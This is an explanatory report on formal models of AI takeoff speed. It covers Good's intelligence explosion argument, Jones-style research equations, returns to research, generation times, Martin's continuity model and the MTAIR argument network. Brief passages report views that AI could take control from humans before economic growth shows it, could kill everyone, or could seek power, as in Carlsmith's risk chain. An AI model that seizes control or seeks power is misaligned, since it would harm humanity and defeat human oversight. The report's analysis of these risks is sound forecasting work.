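# Formal models of AI takeoff speed and the evidence that would tell the hypotheses apart

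## What takeoff speed means and which hypotheses compete

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from helping with some cognitive work to far exceeding people at nearly all of it. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts, and usually also to how the pace of progress changes within it. Speed matters for policy because society would have time to develop new laws, safety methods and jobs over twenty years, but very little over one.

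Most of the disagreement is about a feedback loop. AI research is cognitive work, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* supposes that a coding assistant does 1% of the work of making a new AI system. A later assistant might do 5% or 50%, and a system that can do anything a person can do could do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. Each improvement in AI therefore adds to the effort behind the next one. The formal models are meant to estimate whether it adds enough to make progress speed up, and for how long.

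### Good's argument and what it leaves open

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the best-known statement of this loop in 1965. In an earlier version, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a "baby Newton" for a small further percentage of the cost. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow.

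Good (1965) argues for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

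The 1962 sketch contains a premise missing from these famous sentences, that the last step up in intelligence takes little effort. Without some such premise the conclusion does not follow, because each new design may be harder than the one before, even for a machine that can do all the design work. Suppose that a system twice as good supplies twice the research effort, but the next equal improvement takes three times the effort. That improvement then takes 50% longer than the last one, even though no human is slowing the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good and adds that the loop may run into a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits output however much the other inputs grow. If half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace.

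So full automation of AI research is not enough for lasting acceleration, though even partial automation can raise the pace. A company whose AI could do all the research might still employ people to do it, because of regulation or because firms are slow to change how they work.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" blurs these distinctions. Two of the economists, Cunningham and Whitfill, distinguish three uses of it in a short note about the paper, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some writers apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the making of better models, which has existed for years. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development with no human contribution. A company could truthfully report recursive self-improvement in the weakest sense and leave its readers believing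 it meant the strongest. Cunningham and Whitfill stopped using the phrase as a technical term, and the rest of this report uses "self-sustaining acceleration" instead.

### Doubling times and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency, which modellers write as A, is the inverse of the training compute (the computation used to train a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles every 12 months, its growth is exponential. If successive doublings take 12, 14 and 16 months, A keeps rising, but its growth is slower than exponential. If they take 12, 10 and 8 months, its growth is faster than exponential.

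Mathematically, curves of this faster kind can reach infinity at a definite date. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case. No real quantity reaches infinity, so any such equation eventually stops describing the world, and much of the dispute is about how far AI would get before then.

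Which of the three kinds of growth occurs depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Here the input is the level of A and the output is the speed at which researchers improve it, dA/dt. If a 1% higher A raises dA/dt by exactly 1%, the proportional growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. At an elasticity of 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and at 0.8 it takes about 15% more. An elasticity above one is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth keeps speeding up even though outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware stay fixed.

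Outside inputs have not stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading AI companies is growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips a little over threefold. With inputs rising that fast, A could grow exponentially, or even accelerate for a while, without any help from AI, so a rising curve alone is weak evidence for the loop. The elasticity can also change as A grows, so a process that meets the condition this year may fail it later.

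### Start, length and continuity

When takeoff starts, how long it lasts and whether it is continuous are separate questions, though people often confuse them. For example, one person may expect takeoff to begin in 2045 and finish within months, while another may think it has already begun and will last two decades.

The length of a takeoff depends on where one starts and stops measuring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started earlier, with AI that falls short of human level but already has a huge impact, and stopped at human level, because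 he thought the more important disagreement was about that period. A three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense would therefore cover a different period from one in Bostrom's, and both could happen.

Progress is continuous if capability passes through the intermediate levels along its earlier trend, or along a smooth bend in it, and discontinuous if it leaves that trend abruptly. Continuous progress can still be fast. Davidson gave about a 15% probability to a takeoff of less than a year, even assuming no discontinuity of any kind.

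In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that much of the later debate uses. He called takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He added a similar test that requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The word "slow" is misleading because doubling world output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

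*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1% as much as people did. Total output roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes it a full doubling. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, but it could still look fast to most people living through it, because AI would have grown from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years.

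### Capability and economic output

An advantage of Christiano's definition is that anyone can check it against public statistics. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the statistics would come too late. He argued that AI could take control from humans before growth in output accelerates, and thought this order more likely than the reverse. He therefore considers world output an overrated measure of when powerful AI will arrive and how fast takeoff goes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the field of AI safety, went further in debate with Christiano. He expects growth to stay near its ordinary rate until AI kills everyone, in which case the economic record would never show a takeoff.

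Part of the objection holds even for readers who share neither man's fears, because output depends on deployment, which is slow. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though AI capabilities grew rapidly in that time. Davidson guessed in 2023 that AI able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks might become able to do all of them in about three years, but that deploying it across nearly all those tasks would take about ten.

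The gap may also be more than a delay, because the loop needs only the capabilities that help with AI research. AI could improve rapidly at optimising code while remaining mediocre at most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. Capability and algorithmic efficiency are therefore better measures than output for models of AI research. Output still matters in these models because revenue and investment pay for chips.

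### The four hypotheses

Steady growth is the hypothesis that AI capability keeps growing at about its present proportional rate. The main reason to believe it is the record of smooth past progress. Under this hypothesis, AI assistance is one more input, and it roughly makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Yudkowsky, who disagrees, roughly attributed a related argument to the economist Robin Hanson: a world full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries has grown about exponentially for decades, and no single AI will contribute more than a tiny part of the total. This argument is a stronger reason to expect no abrupt break than to expect no speed-up, and in the scenario that goes with it, the growth rate gradually rises as AI takes over more of the work.

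Temporary acceleration is the hypothesis that AI speeds up AI research for a time, until a bottleneck or diminishing returns slow it again. Much of the case for it comes from researchers who emphasise computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu examine whether more cognitive labour helps much without more computing power for experiments. They tried to estimate how far labour can substitute for compute, but their findings were inconclusive, and the answer remains unknown. Gundlach and co-authors find that past algorithmic improvements have helped mainly at large scale, so better algorithms may bring little until larger computers are built to run them. If a shortage of compute is already limiting research, there may be no visible acceleration at all, and this hypothesis becomes similar to steady growth.

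Davidson and Kokotajlo have argued for something close to self-sustaining acceleration, mainly because software feedback can run quickly. Better algorithms need no new factories, and Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. Once AI matches people at research, existing chips could run an enormous number of AI researchers. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. But his 2023 model also lets spending and hardware grow, so a short takeoff in that model does not by itself imply that software alone could sustain the acceleration.

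Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of a sudden jump, the hypothesis that capability abruptly departs from its earlier trend once some threshold is crossed. He reasons from human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Gains in intelligence therefore do not seem to require exponentially growing effort. Unlike humans, an AI could also use its discoveries to give itself a bigger or faster brain. He has argued too that a self-improving system should either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

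Christiano disagrees, and the two later made a bet on a related question. He points out that a somewhat worse version of a thing is usually easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a transformative AI would have nearly as large an effect. Weaker systems should therefore change the world, and speed up research, well before the strongest one arrives. He grants that nuclear weapons are a large exception. He considers the comparison with evolution weak because natural selection did not select apes for scientific ability, whereas companies are trying to make every generation of AI useful. His view is best read as a denial of the sudden jump, and it is compatible with very fast acceleration of either kind. He was not certain of it, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his probability of a fast takeoff as about one third.

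A later essay on the other side, *Foom and doom 1*, puts the burden of proof on the gradualists. It argues that takeoff can be smooth only if some bottleneck that is slow to remove limits progress throughout. Gradualists can say of any one ingredient that it will be easy to obtain and that something else will limit progress instead, but they cannot say this of every ingredient. It seems fair to ask them to name the bottleneck, and the researchers who stress compute have at least named a candidate.

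The table below gives invented doubling times for a measure such as algorithmic efficiency, to show the pattern that goes with each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Months that each successive doubling takes |
|---|---|
| Steady growth | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Temporary acceleration | 12, 10, 9, 9, 11, 13 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration (outside inputs fixed) | 12, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 |
| Sudden jump | 12, 12, 12, then several within weeks |

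Temporary and self-sustaining acceleration look the same after three doublings. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such data favor one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Suppose that doublings of 12, 10 and 9 months have an 80% probability under either kind of acceleration and, because of measurement noise, a 10% probability under steady growth. The ratio against steady growth is then eight, so someone who began with even odds should move to eight to one in favor of acceleration. The ratio between the two kinds of acceleration is one, so the data don't change those odds.

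The sudden jump is harder to test. Before the threshold is reached, it predicts the same smooth record as steady growth, so years without a jump count against it only to the extent that its supporters expected one by then. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance where the threshold lies or what should look different on the way there. This is one reason Yudkowsky himself called in 2013 for each camp to write its position as a curve that past observations could refute.

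## Theory: turning a verbal argument into an equation

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked each camp to write down its return curves, which show how much capability a given amount of thinking or computing produces. He expected the exercise to help mainly by forcing people to state assumptions they had been using without noticing.

Yudkowsky imagined formalising the debate in three stages. People would first formalise each position separately, then build a common model showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and far more ambitious stage would start from a wide range of possible curves, discount those that fit history badly and calculate what the rest imply about the future. He thought the whole project might take a doctoral thesis or a funded team, and that it would settle a few yes-or-no questions but give no exact figures. He believed that history already rules out most regular curves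 that do not lead to an explosion, but he argued for this in words and left the formal work as an open problem.

Yudkowsky's paper contains a small example of turning a verbal argument into an equation. A sceptic might argue that most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. Yudkowsky writes this as a return of log(w) on w units of cognitive work. An AI that reinvests the return then gets log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later rounds change almost nothing, so self-improvement stalls. This conclusion depends on the logarithm, so anyone who doubts it knows which assumption to challenge. Yudkowsky suggests asking how such steep computing requirements fit with the human brain, which is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

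### Steps in a translation

A fuller translation usually goes through these steps:

1. Choose the quantity that changes, such as algorithmic efficiency or world output.
2. Say what drives its rate of change, for example the amount of research.
3. Decide what stays fixed. A claim about software alone requires a fixed stock of chips.
4. Pick the simplest form that expresses the claim. To express that each extra researcher helps a little less than the last, a power below one is enough.
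5. Check extreme cases, such as no researchers or a million times as many, and drop the form if the answers are absurd.
6. Solve the equation, on paper or by simulation.
7. Read off something that people can observe, preferably before the takeoff is over.

The choice of quantity can determine whether progress appears to be speeding up, so people who disagree about acceleration may just be using different scales. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example from chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A steady gain in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players, corresponds to exponentially rising odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same series of chess programs has therefore improved linearly on one reasonable scale and exponentially on another.

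Algorithmic efficiency avoids much of this trouble because it measures a physical quantity, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. But a more efficient AI isn't necessarily more intelligent. Ord points out that an explosion in efficiency would be an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards models of this kind as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

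### Better AI speeds up research, but ideas get harder to find

Suppose someone claims that better AI speeds up research but that ideas get harder to find. The quantity that changes is algorithmic efficiency, A. Research effort, R, drives it, where R combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general:

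dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. At λ = 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of R^λ / A^β, so if effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

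The extreme cases look sensible. If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed team produces exponential growth forever. For any β above zero, a fixed team produces slower than exponential growth. If β is one, for example, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If λ is zero, extra researchers add nothing, even if they are a million AI researchers.

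So when ideas get harder to find, exponential progress needs exponentially growing effort. If R grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times g. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is how many times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For example, if effort has been doubling every 12 months and algorithmic efficiency every 8 months, r is 1.5. In principle, people can estimate r from the record of human research, before AI does any of the work.

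Now suppose AI takes over the research while the number of chips stays fixed. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. This step makes two assumptions. A measures training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run each one, so the compute needed for training and the compute needed for running have to fall together. The extra researchers must also be useful without extra chips for experiments.

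With R proportional to A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. The proportional growth rate is now k · A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r greater than one. In words, a doubling of A doubles the research workforce and so multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also makes the next proportional improvement 2^β times as hard. Acceleration sustains itself if the workforce effect is larger. If AI's contribution makes research effort rise only as A^s, the same steps give the condition s · r > 1, and the fully automated case is s = 1.

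This is the elasticity condition from the previous section, since 1 + λ − β is the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. Ord uses r for that exponent, whereas r here means λ/β. The two values generally differ when β ≠ 1, but both cross 1 at λ = β.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β set to one and a first doubling of 12 months, the results are:

| Returns to research, r | Months taken by the first four doublings | Size of A after 36 months |
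|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 68 times the start |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 8 times the start |
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | 5.8 times the start |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. The two lower rows are hard to tell apart at first. After two years, A has grown fourfold at r = 1 and about 3.5-fold at r = 0.7, and ordinary measurement error could easily be as large as that difference.

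The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. In the top row, β = 1 and r = 1.5 require λ to be 1.5, so twice as many researchers would have to make nearly three times as much progress. Economists usually keep λ at one or below. With the more ordinary values λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.5, but the doublings take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months, and the infinite series adds up to about 75 months instead of 41. Forecasting speed therefore requires separate estimates of λ and β, not just their ratio. Researchers such as Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, have concentrated on the prior question of whether r is above one, for which the record of past research gives some evidence.

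### Sudden or gradual

"The change will be sudden" is harder to translate, because it is unclear how to measure suddenness. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* expresses the size of a jump as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a measure has been rising by 10% a year and one invention raises it by 61% at once, the jump is worth five years. AI Impacts had seen no argument that convinced it that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare, though it considers the question open. We can use this measure to check whether a jump has happened, but to learn what would come before one, we need an account of how capability grows.

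In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equal to optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). To make predictions from this ratio, one must specify how both parts behave. Sammy Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, explains how Bostrom does so. If intelligence, I, has grown exponentially while people applied a constant effort, c, then recalcitrance must have fallen in proportion to 1/I, which gives dI/dt = c · I. Once the system can work on itself, its own intelligence adds to the outside effort, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I) · I. The I² term produces a vertical asymptote.

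In 2008 Yudkowsky had considered researchers who run on computers that their own research makes faster. He wrote dy/dt = e^y, where y is the thinking time the researchers have experienced. If the outside effort is left out of Bostrom's equation, intelligence follows the same curve as the speed of thought in Yudkowsky's, as Martin noticed, although the two equations look quite different. Evidence for that curve would therefore not favour either account over the other.

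The assumption of constant effort is a bigger problem. In the notation of the first translation, Bostrom's version has λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite. Jones would attribute the same exponential record to growing effort on an ever harder problem. Checking whether effort stayed constant can decide between them, and it plainly did not at the leading AI companies, whose staff has grown fast. Bostrom acknowledged that returns might diminish, though he thought the evidence pointed to accelerating returns. His equation still seems to me a poor guide to whether an explosion will happen, because the explosion follows from an assumption that the recent record contradicts.

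Martin used it for something else, to compare a sudden takeoff with a gradual one. In Bostrom's version, a system's intelligence contributes nothing to its own improvement until a threshold and everything afterwards. Martin replaced this switch with a share, f, that rises smoothly from zero to one as intelligence grows:

dI/dt = c · I + m · f(I) · I²

f(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(I − H)))

H is the threshold, which Martin identifies with human-level general AI. The number m sets how powerful self-improvement is, and d sets how abruptly it becomes possible. If d is very large, f jumps from zero to one at H, as in Bostrom's version. If d is small, f rises slowly, and the system already helps a little with research well before the threshold.

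To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, let c and m be 1 and H be 3. In a gradual case with d = 2, growth is about 2% faster than the old trend when intelligence is at a third of the threshold, and 24% faster at two thirds. In an abrupt case with d = 10, growth is less than 0.01% faster at either point. At the threshold, growth is 2.5 times the old rate in both cases. A gradualist should therefore expect a visible speed-up before the threshold, while someone who believes in a sudden jump should expect almost none.

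Martin's simulations had the same pattern, and the gradual runs also reached the threshold sooner. With d = 0.5, the system reached it at time 1.5 in the model's units, whereas the abrupt run took more than 2. This agrees with Christiano's view that a slow takeoff means a larger effect on the world earlier. Martin then chose a powerful form of self-improvement (m = 5) and scaled the results so that ordinary growth doubled output in 23 years. In a gradual run, output then doubled in about nine years, then four, then one, which passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The abrupt run went directly from 23-year doublings to one of about a year.

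Martin called it "irresponsible" to apply the result to the real economy, and this was only the second set of parameters he tried. The result shows that Christiano's description is coherent, but it doesn't show how probable that description is.

The finding that gradual takeoffs come sooner also depends on giving both cases the same threshold. Lowering d while holding H fixed gives the system more research ability below the threshold and somewhat less just above it, so the gain comes before the loss. A gradualist who expected AI to become fully useful for research only at a much higher level would use a larger H, and takeoff could then come later than in the abrupt case. Simulations can't determine the right value of H. If d is large, the data from before the threshold look nearly the same whether H is 3 or 30. Believers in a sudden jump would have to specify H in advance, but that requires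 a scale of intelligence on which the positions of today's systems and the threshold are both known, and nobody has one.

A commenter on Martin's post separately objected that the two camps disagree mainly about whether takeoff happens in one system or across many. Martin thought this disagreement followed from the one about abruptness, because a sudden change in growth would let a single project pull far ahead. That may be right, but an equation with a single I cannot represent competing projects, so it cannot test that claim.

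### How long one generation takes

In Jones's equation with automated research, all growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord argues that this merges two kinds of explosive growth, because a quantity can eventually outgrow every exponential and still be finite at every date. He calls growth "singular" only if it reaches infinity at a definite date.

If dA/dt = f(A), growing by a small amount dA takes time dA/f(A). Growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time, if these times add up to a finite total as A goes from its starting value to infinity. The total is finite for f(A) = A^1.5 but infinite for f(A) = A · log(A), even though the proportional growth rate keeps rising in both cases.

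The two can look very similar in practice. Suppose that A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If dA/dt is proportional to A · log(A), the first four doublings take 12, 7.0, 5.0 and 3.9 months. If it is proportional to A^1.5, they take 12, 8.5, 6.0 and 4.2 months. The first curve, which has no asymptote, is faster at first and completes its eighth doubling slightly earlier. By month 41, however, it has completed only nine doublings, while the second has reached infinity. Someone with a few years of data, however accurate, could not tell which curve they were on unless they already knew the form of the equation.

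Ord concludes that a measured elasticity above one is some evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below one is some evidence against it, but that neither is proof. Treating either as proof is the sort of mistake Yudkowsky warned about in 2013, when he said that the range of candidate curves must be broad enough to include something like the truth.

Ord thinks growth that is explosive but not singular becomes the normal case once one accounts for generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Without generation time, only a narrow set of equations produces such growth. In a differential equation, every improvement speeds up research instantly. A real AI system begins to help only after people or other AI systems have designed, trained and started running it.

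Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much this can matter. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that were released with a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had multiplied by the same factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or about 1,200 times as fast.

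Suppose that no generation of AI can take less than three months. At most four generations then fit into a year, and each adds a finite improvement, so however large the improvements become, A is finite at every date and has no vertical asymptote. For A to reach infinity, generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Generation times that halve at every step shrink quickly enough, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not, because their total grows without limit. If the generation times do have a finite total, each improvement can be quite small, as long as the improvements together have no upper bound.

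If each generation in the r = 1.5 example takes at least three months and produces one doubling, the first five doublings still take 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 and 3.0 months. Each later doubling takes three months, so growth becomes exponential, at four times the initial rate. The minimum mainly delays the later part of the takeoff. A thousandfold improvement takes about 49 months instead of 40, and a millionfold improvement takes about 79 months instead of 41.

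The minimum time applies to each generation, not to each doubling of A. If every generation takes three months but A first doubles, then quadruples, then grows eightfold, and so on, the doubling time falls towards zero. Growth is then faster than exponential, but A still does not reach infinity in finite time, so shrinking doubling times do not prove that growth is approaching an asymptote.

Whether such a minimum exists is an empirical question, and Ord mostly relies on judgment here. He notes that the loops in AI research vary in length. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that feeds it instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out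 of improvements if nothing else changes. This seems plausible to me, though data would help. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would provide some.

Ord thinks growth will probably be exponential at a human pace, then accelerate as generation times fall, then become exponential again at a much faster machine pace, and finally plateau. Of the four hypotheses, this is closest to temporary acceleration, except that growth would stay at the high rate for some time before slowing. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

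### Arguments as linked nodes

Many claims about takeoff are hard to write as a rate of change. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) instead maps the debate as a network. Each node is a hypothesis or a point of disagreement, and an arrow between two nodes means that the answer to one affects the probability of the other. The project built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and put the network into software that accepts probability estimates.

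*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the project's nodes on takeoff. In this part of the network, software leads to an intelligence explosion if three conditions hold once AI can do almost all the cognitive work in the economy. First, further improvements must not become harder at an exponential rate or faster. Second, there must be no upper limit to intelligence just above the human level. Third, progress must depend mainly on earlier gains in intelligence, not on something like physical processes that nobody can speed up. If someone gives the first condition a probability of 60%, the second 80% given the first, and the third 50% given both, the network yields a 24% probability of an explosion by this route. Someone who finds that figure too low has to dispute at least one of the three probabilities or the list of conditions.

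An arrow in the network can represent evidence rather than causation. For example, one leads from the date at which advanced AI arrives to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early date is evidence that few are left. The equations in this section can't represent this kind of inference.

The network also separates things that Martin's equation combines. In the equation, a jump always comes from self-improvement. MTAIR has a separate node for a jump without self-improvement, which could happen if the other components work only once the last one is in place. The project's example is whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, since a copy that is 99% finished might have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. The project interprets Yudkowsky as expecting both such a jump and an intelligence explosion, Christiano as expecting only the explosion, and Hanson as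 expecting neither, but still an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Another node covers whether there is one project or many, which a commenter had found missing from Martin's equation.

However, the network gives much less information about timing, because the explosion node holds a probability rather than a curve. There is therefore no series of doubling times to compare with measured progress. Some nodes also remain vague. The probability of a jump depends on whether few or many breakthroughs remain, and "few" provisionally means up to two major new approaches and nine smaller advances. But the project has not settled what counts as a fundamental breakthrough, so two people could enter the same answer and mean different things by it. The project also puts intelligence, capability and economic usefulness on one scale, which its members acknowledge is a simplification.

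### What numbers add and what they cost

Someone who believes that ideas get harder to find "fairly quickly" has to turn this into a number before the first equation gives any answer, and may have no basis for choosing between β = 0.9 and β = 1.1. Near the threshold, a difference this small can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. With β = 1 and r = 1.1, doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, and the idealised equation reaches infinity after about 15 years. With r = 0.9, they take 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months, and growth keeps slowing forever. Ord points out that these models are generally extremely sensitive near their borderlines, while measurements of AI capability are rough.

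An equation can give a false impression of precision, because the computer prints many decimal places and readers may forget that somebody guessed the inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, adds that experts on catastrophic AI risk dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the values of key parameters, and that most work on the subject expresses uncertainty by telling several stories rather than by giving explicit probabilities. Using a range of values for β does not account for an error in the form of the equation, such as a missing minimum on generation time.

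*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the MTAIR project, replies that the uncertainty exists with or without a model, and that a model can at least display it. The paper calls for models that subject experts can inspect without being programmers, that let people enter their own assumptions, and that use probability distributions instead of single numbers. It acknowledges that one expert may give a probability of 15% where another gives 80%, and proposes fitting a second distribution to the experts' answers to show how much they disagree.

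They demonstrate this on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into a chain of six propositions. Based on estimates from several reviewers, the median probability of catastrophe is 9.15%. According to the fitted distribution, about a tenth of experts would put it above 17%, and about a twentieth above 27%. The distribution is far more informative than the median, and opinions differ too much for the median's second decimal place to be meaningful. However, some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's breakdown and left answers blank. The fitted distribution therefore covers disagreement about the numbers but leaves out much of the harder problem, disagreement about the structure.

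The project's members also point to a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara in California. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had disagreed for decades about what to do with them. After analysts introduced a model that set out the assumptions, objectives and options, 20 of the 22 organisations supported the same plan. This is good evidence that models can help opponents talk to each other, but weaker evidence for models of takeoff, because people could study platforms that already existed, and because agreement on a plan does not show that the model's predictions were right.

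As a partial safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested trusting a complicated model more when a simple version of the argument gives roughly the same answer. The condition r > 1 does well by this standard because it can be stated in one sentence: doubling AI's efficiency must speed up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. The prediction of infinite progress within 41 months does badly, because it disappears if A · log(A) replaces a power of A, or if each generation of AI takes at least three months. Either change would barely affect the first few doublings.

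## Theory: feedback loops and bottlenecks

The condition r > 1 applies to a company whose AI already does all the research and needs no extra chips to test its ideas. No company is in that position yet, so Cunningham and colleagues begin *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with a simpler model and add one link at a time. They draw each version as a diagram with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce, and give each arrow an elasticity.

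### From efficiency to capability and back

The simplest diagram has one loop, in which algorithmic efficiency, A, affects how fast a fixed team can improve it. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of this loop is 1−β. It would exceed one only if every discovery made the next so much easier that the same team sped up forever. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have elasticities well below one, and studies of software and AI algorithms also put the elasticity below one.

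The next version adds capability, C, meaning what a model can do. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, T, which stays fixed for now. More capable models speed up research, which raises efficiency and so raises capability further. The paper calls this the core feedback loop.

Suppose that a 1% increase in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that each 1% increase in capability raises the pace of algorithmic progress by 0.3%. By this route, a 1% increase in efficiency raises the pace by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%. Elasticities multiply along a loop because each link scales the percentage change produced by the link before it.

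The loops' effects on the pace add up. If the direct effect of efficiency on its own improvement is 0.5 and the loop through AI contributes 0.6, the total is 1.1. Because this is above one, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. If capability raised the pace by only 0.2% per 1%, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow. Growth can therefore accelerate even if neither loop exceeds one by itself. The loop through AI only has to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is β = 0.5 in this example.

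### The three factors

To connect the core loop with historical data, Cunningham and colleagues let capability work through research effort, R, which raises the pace of progress with elasticity λ. The total exceeds one if

(1 − β) + λ · (response of R to C) · (response of C to A) > 1

where each response is an elasticity. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) · (response of R to C) · (response of C to A) > 1

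This is the condition s · r > 1 from the previous section, with s split into two parts that people can study separately. For example, if r is 1.2 and capability rises by 2% for each 1% gain in efficiency, acceleration sustains itself when each 1% gain in capability raises research effort by more than about 0.42%.

Capability has no natural unit, but this does not matter here. Squaring the capability scale doubles the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficiency and halves the research effort added by each 1% of capability, so the product of the two factors stays the same. Combining factors from studies that use different scales would be a mistake.

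Combining all the inputs into R assumes that a unit of effort from an AI draws on the existing stock of ideas in the same way as a unit from a person. Modellers rely on this assumption when they apply an r estimated from human research to AI research. If AI researchers are good at a kind of idea that runs out sooner, the historical r is too high for them.

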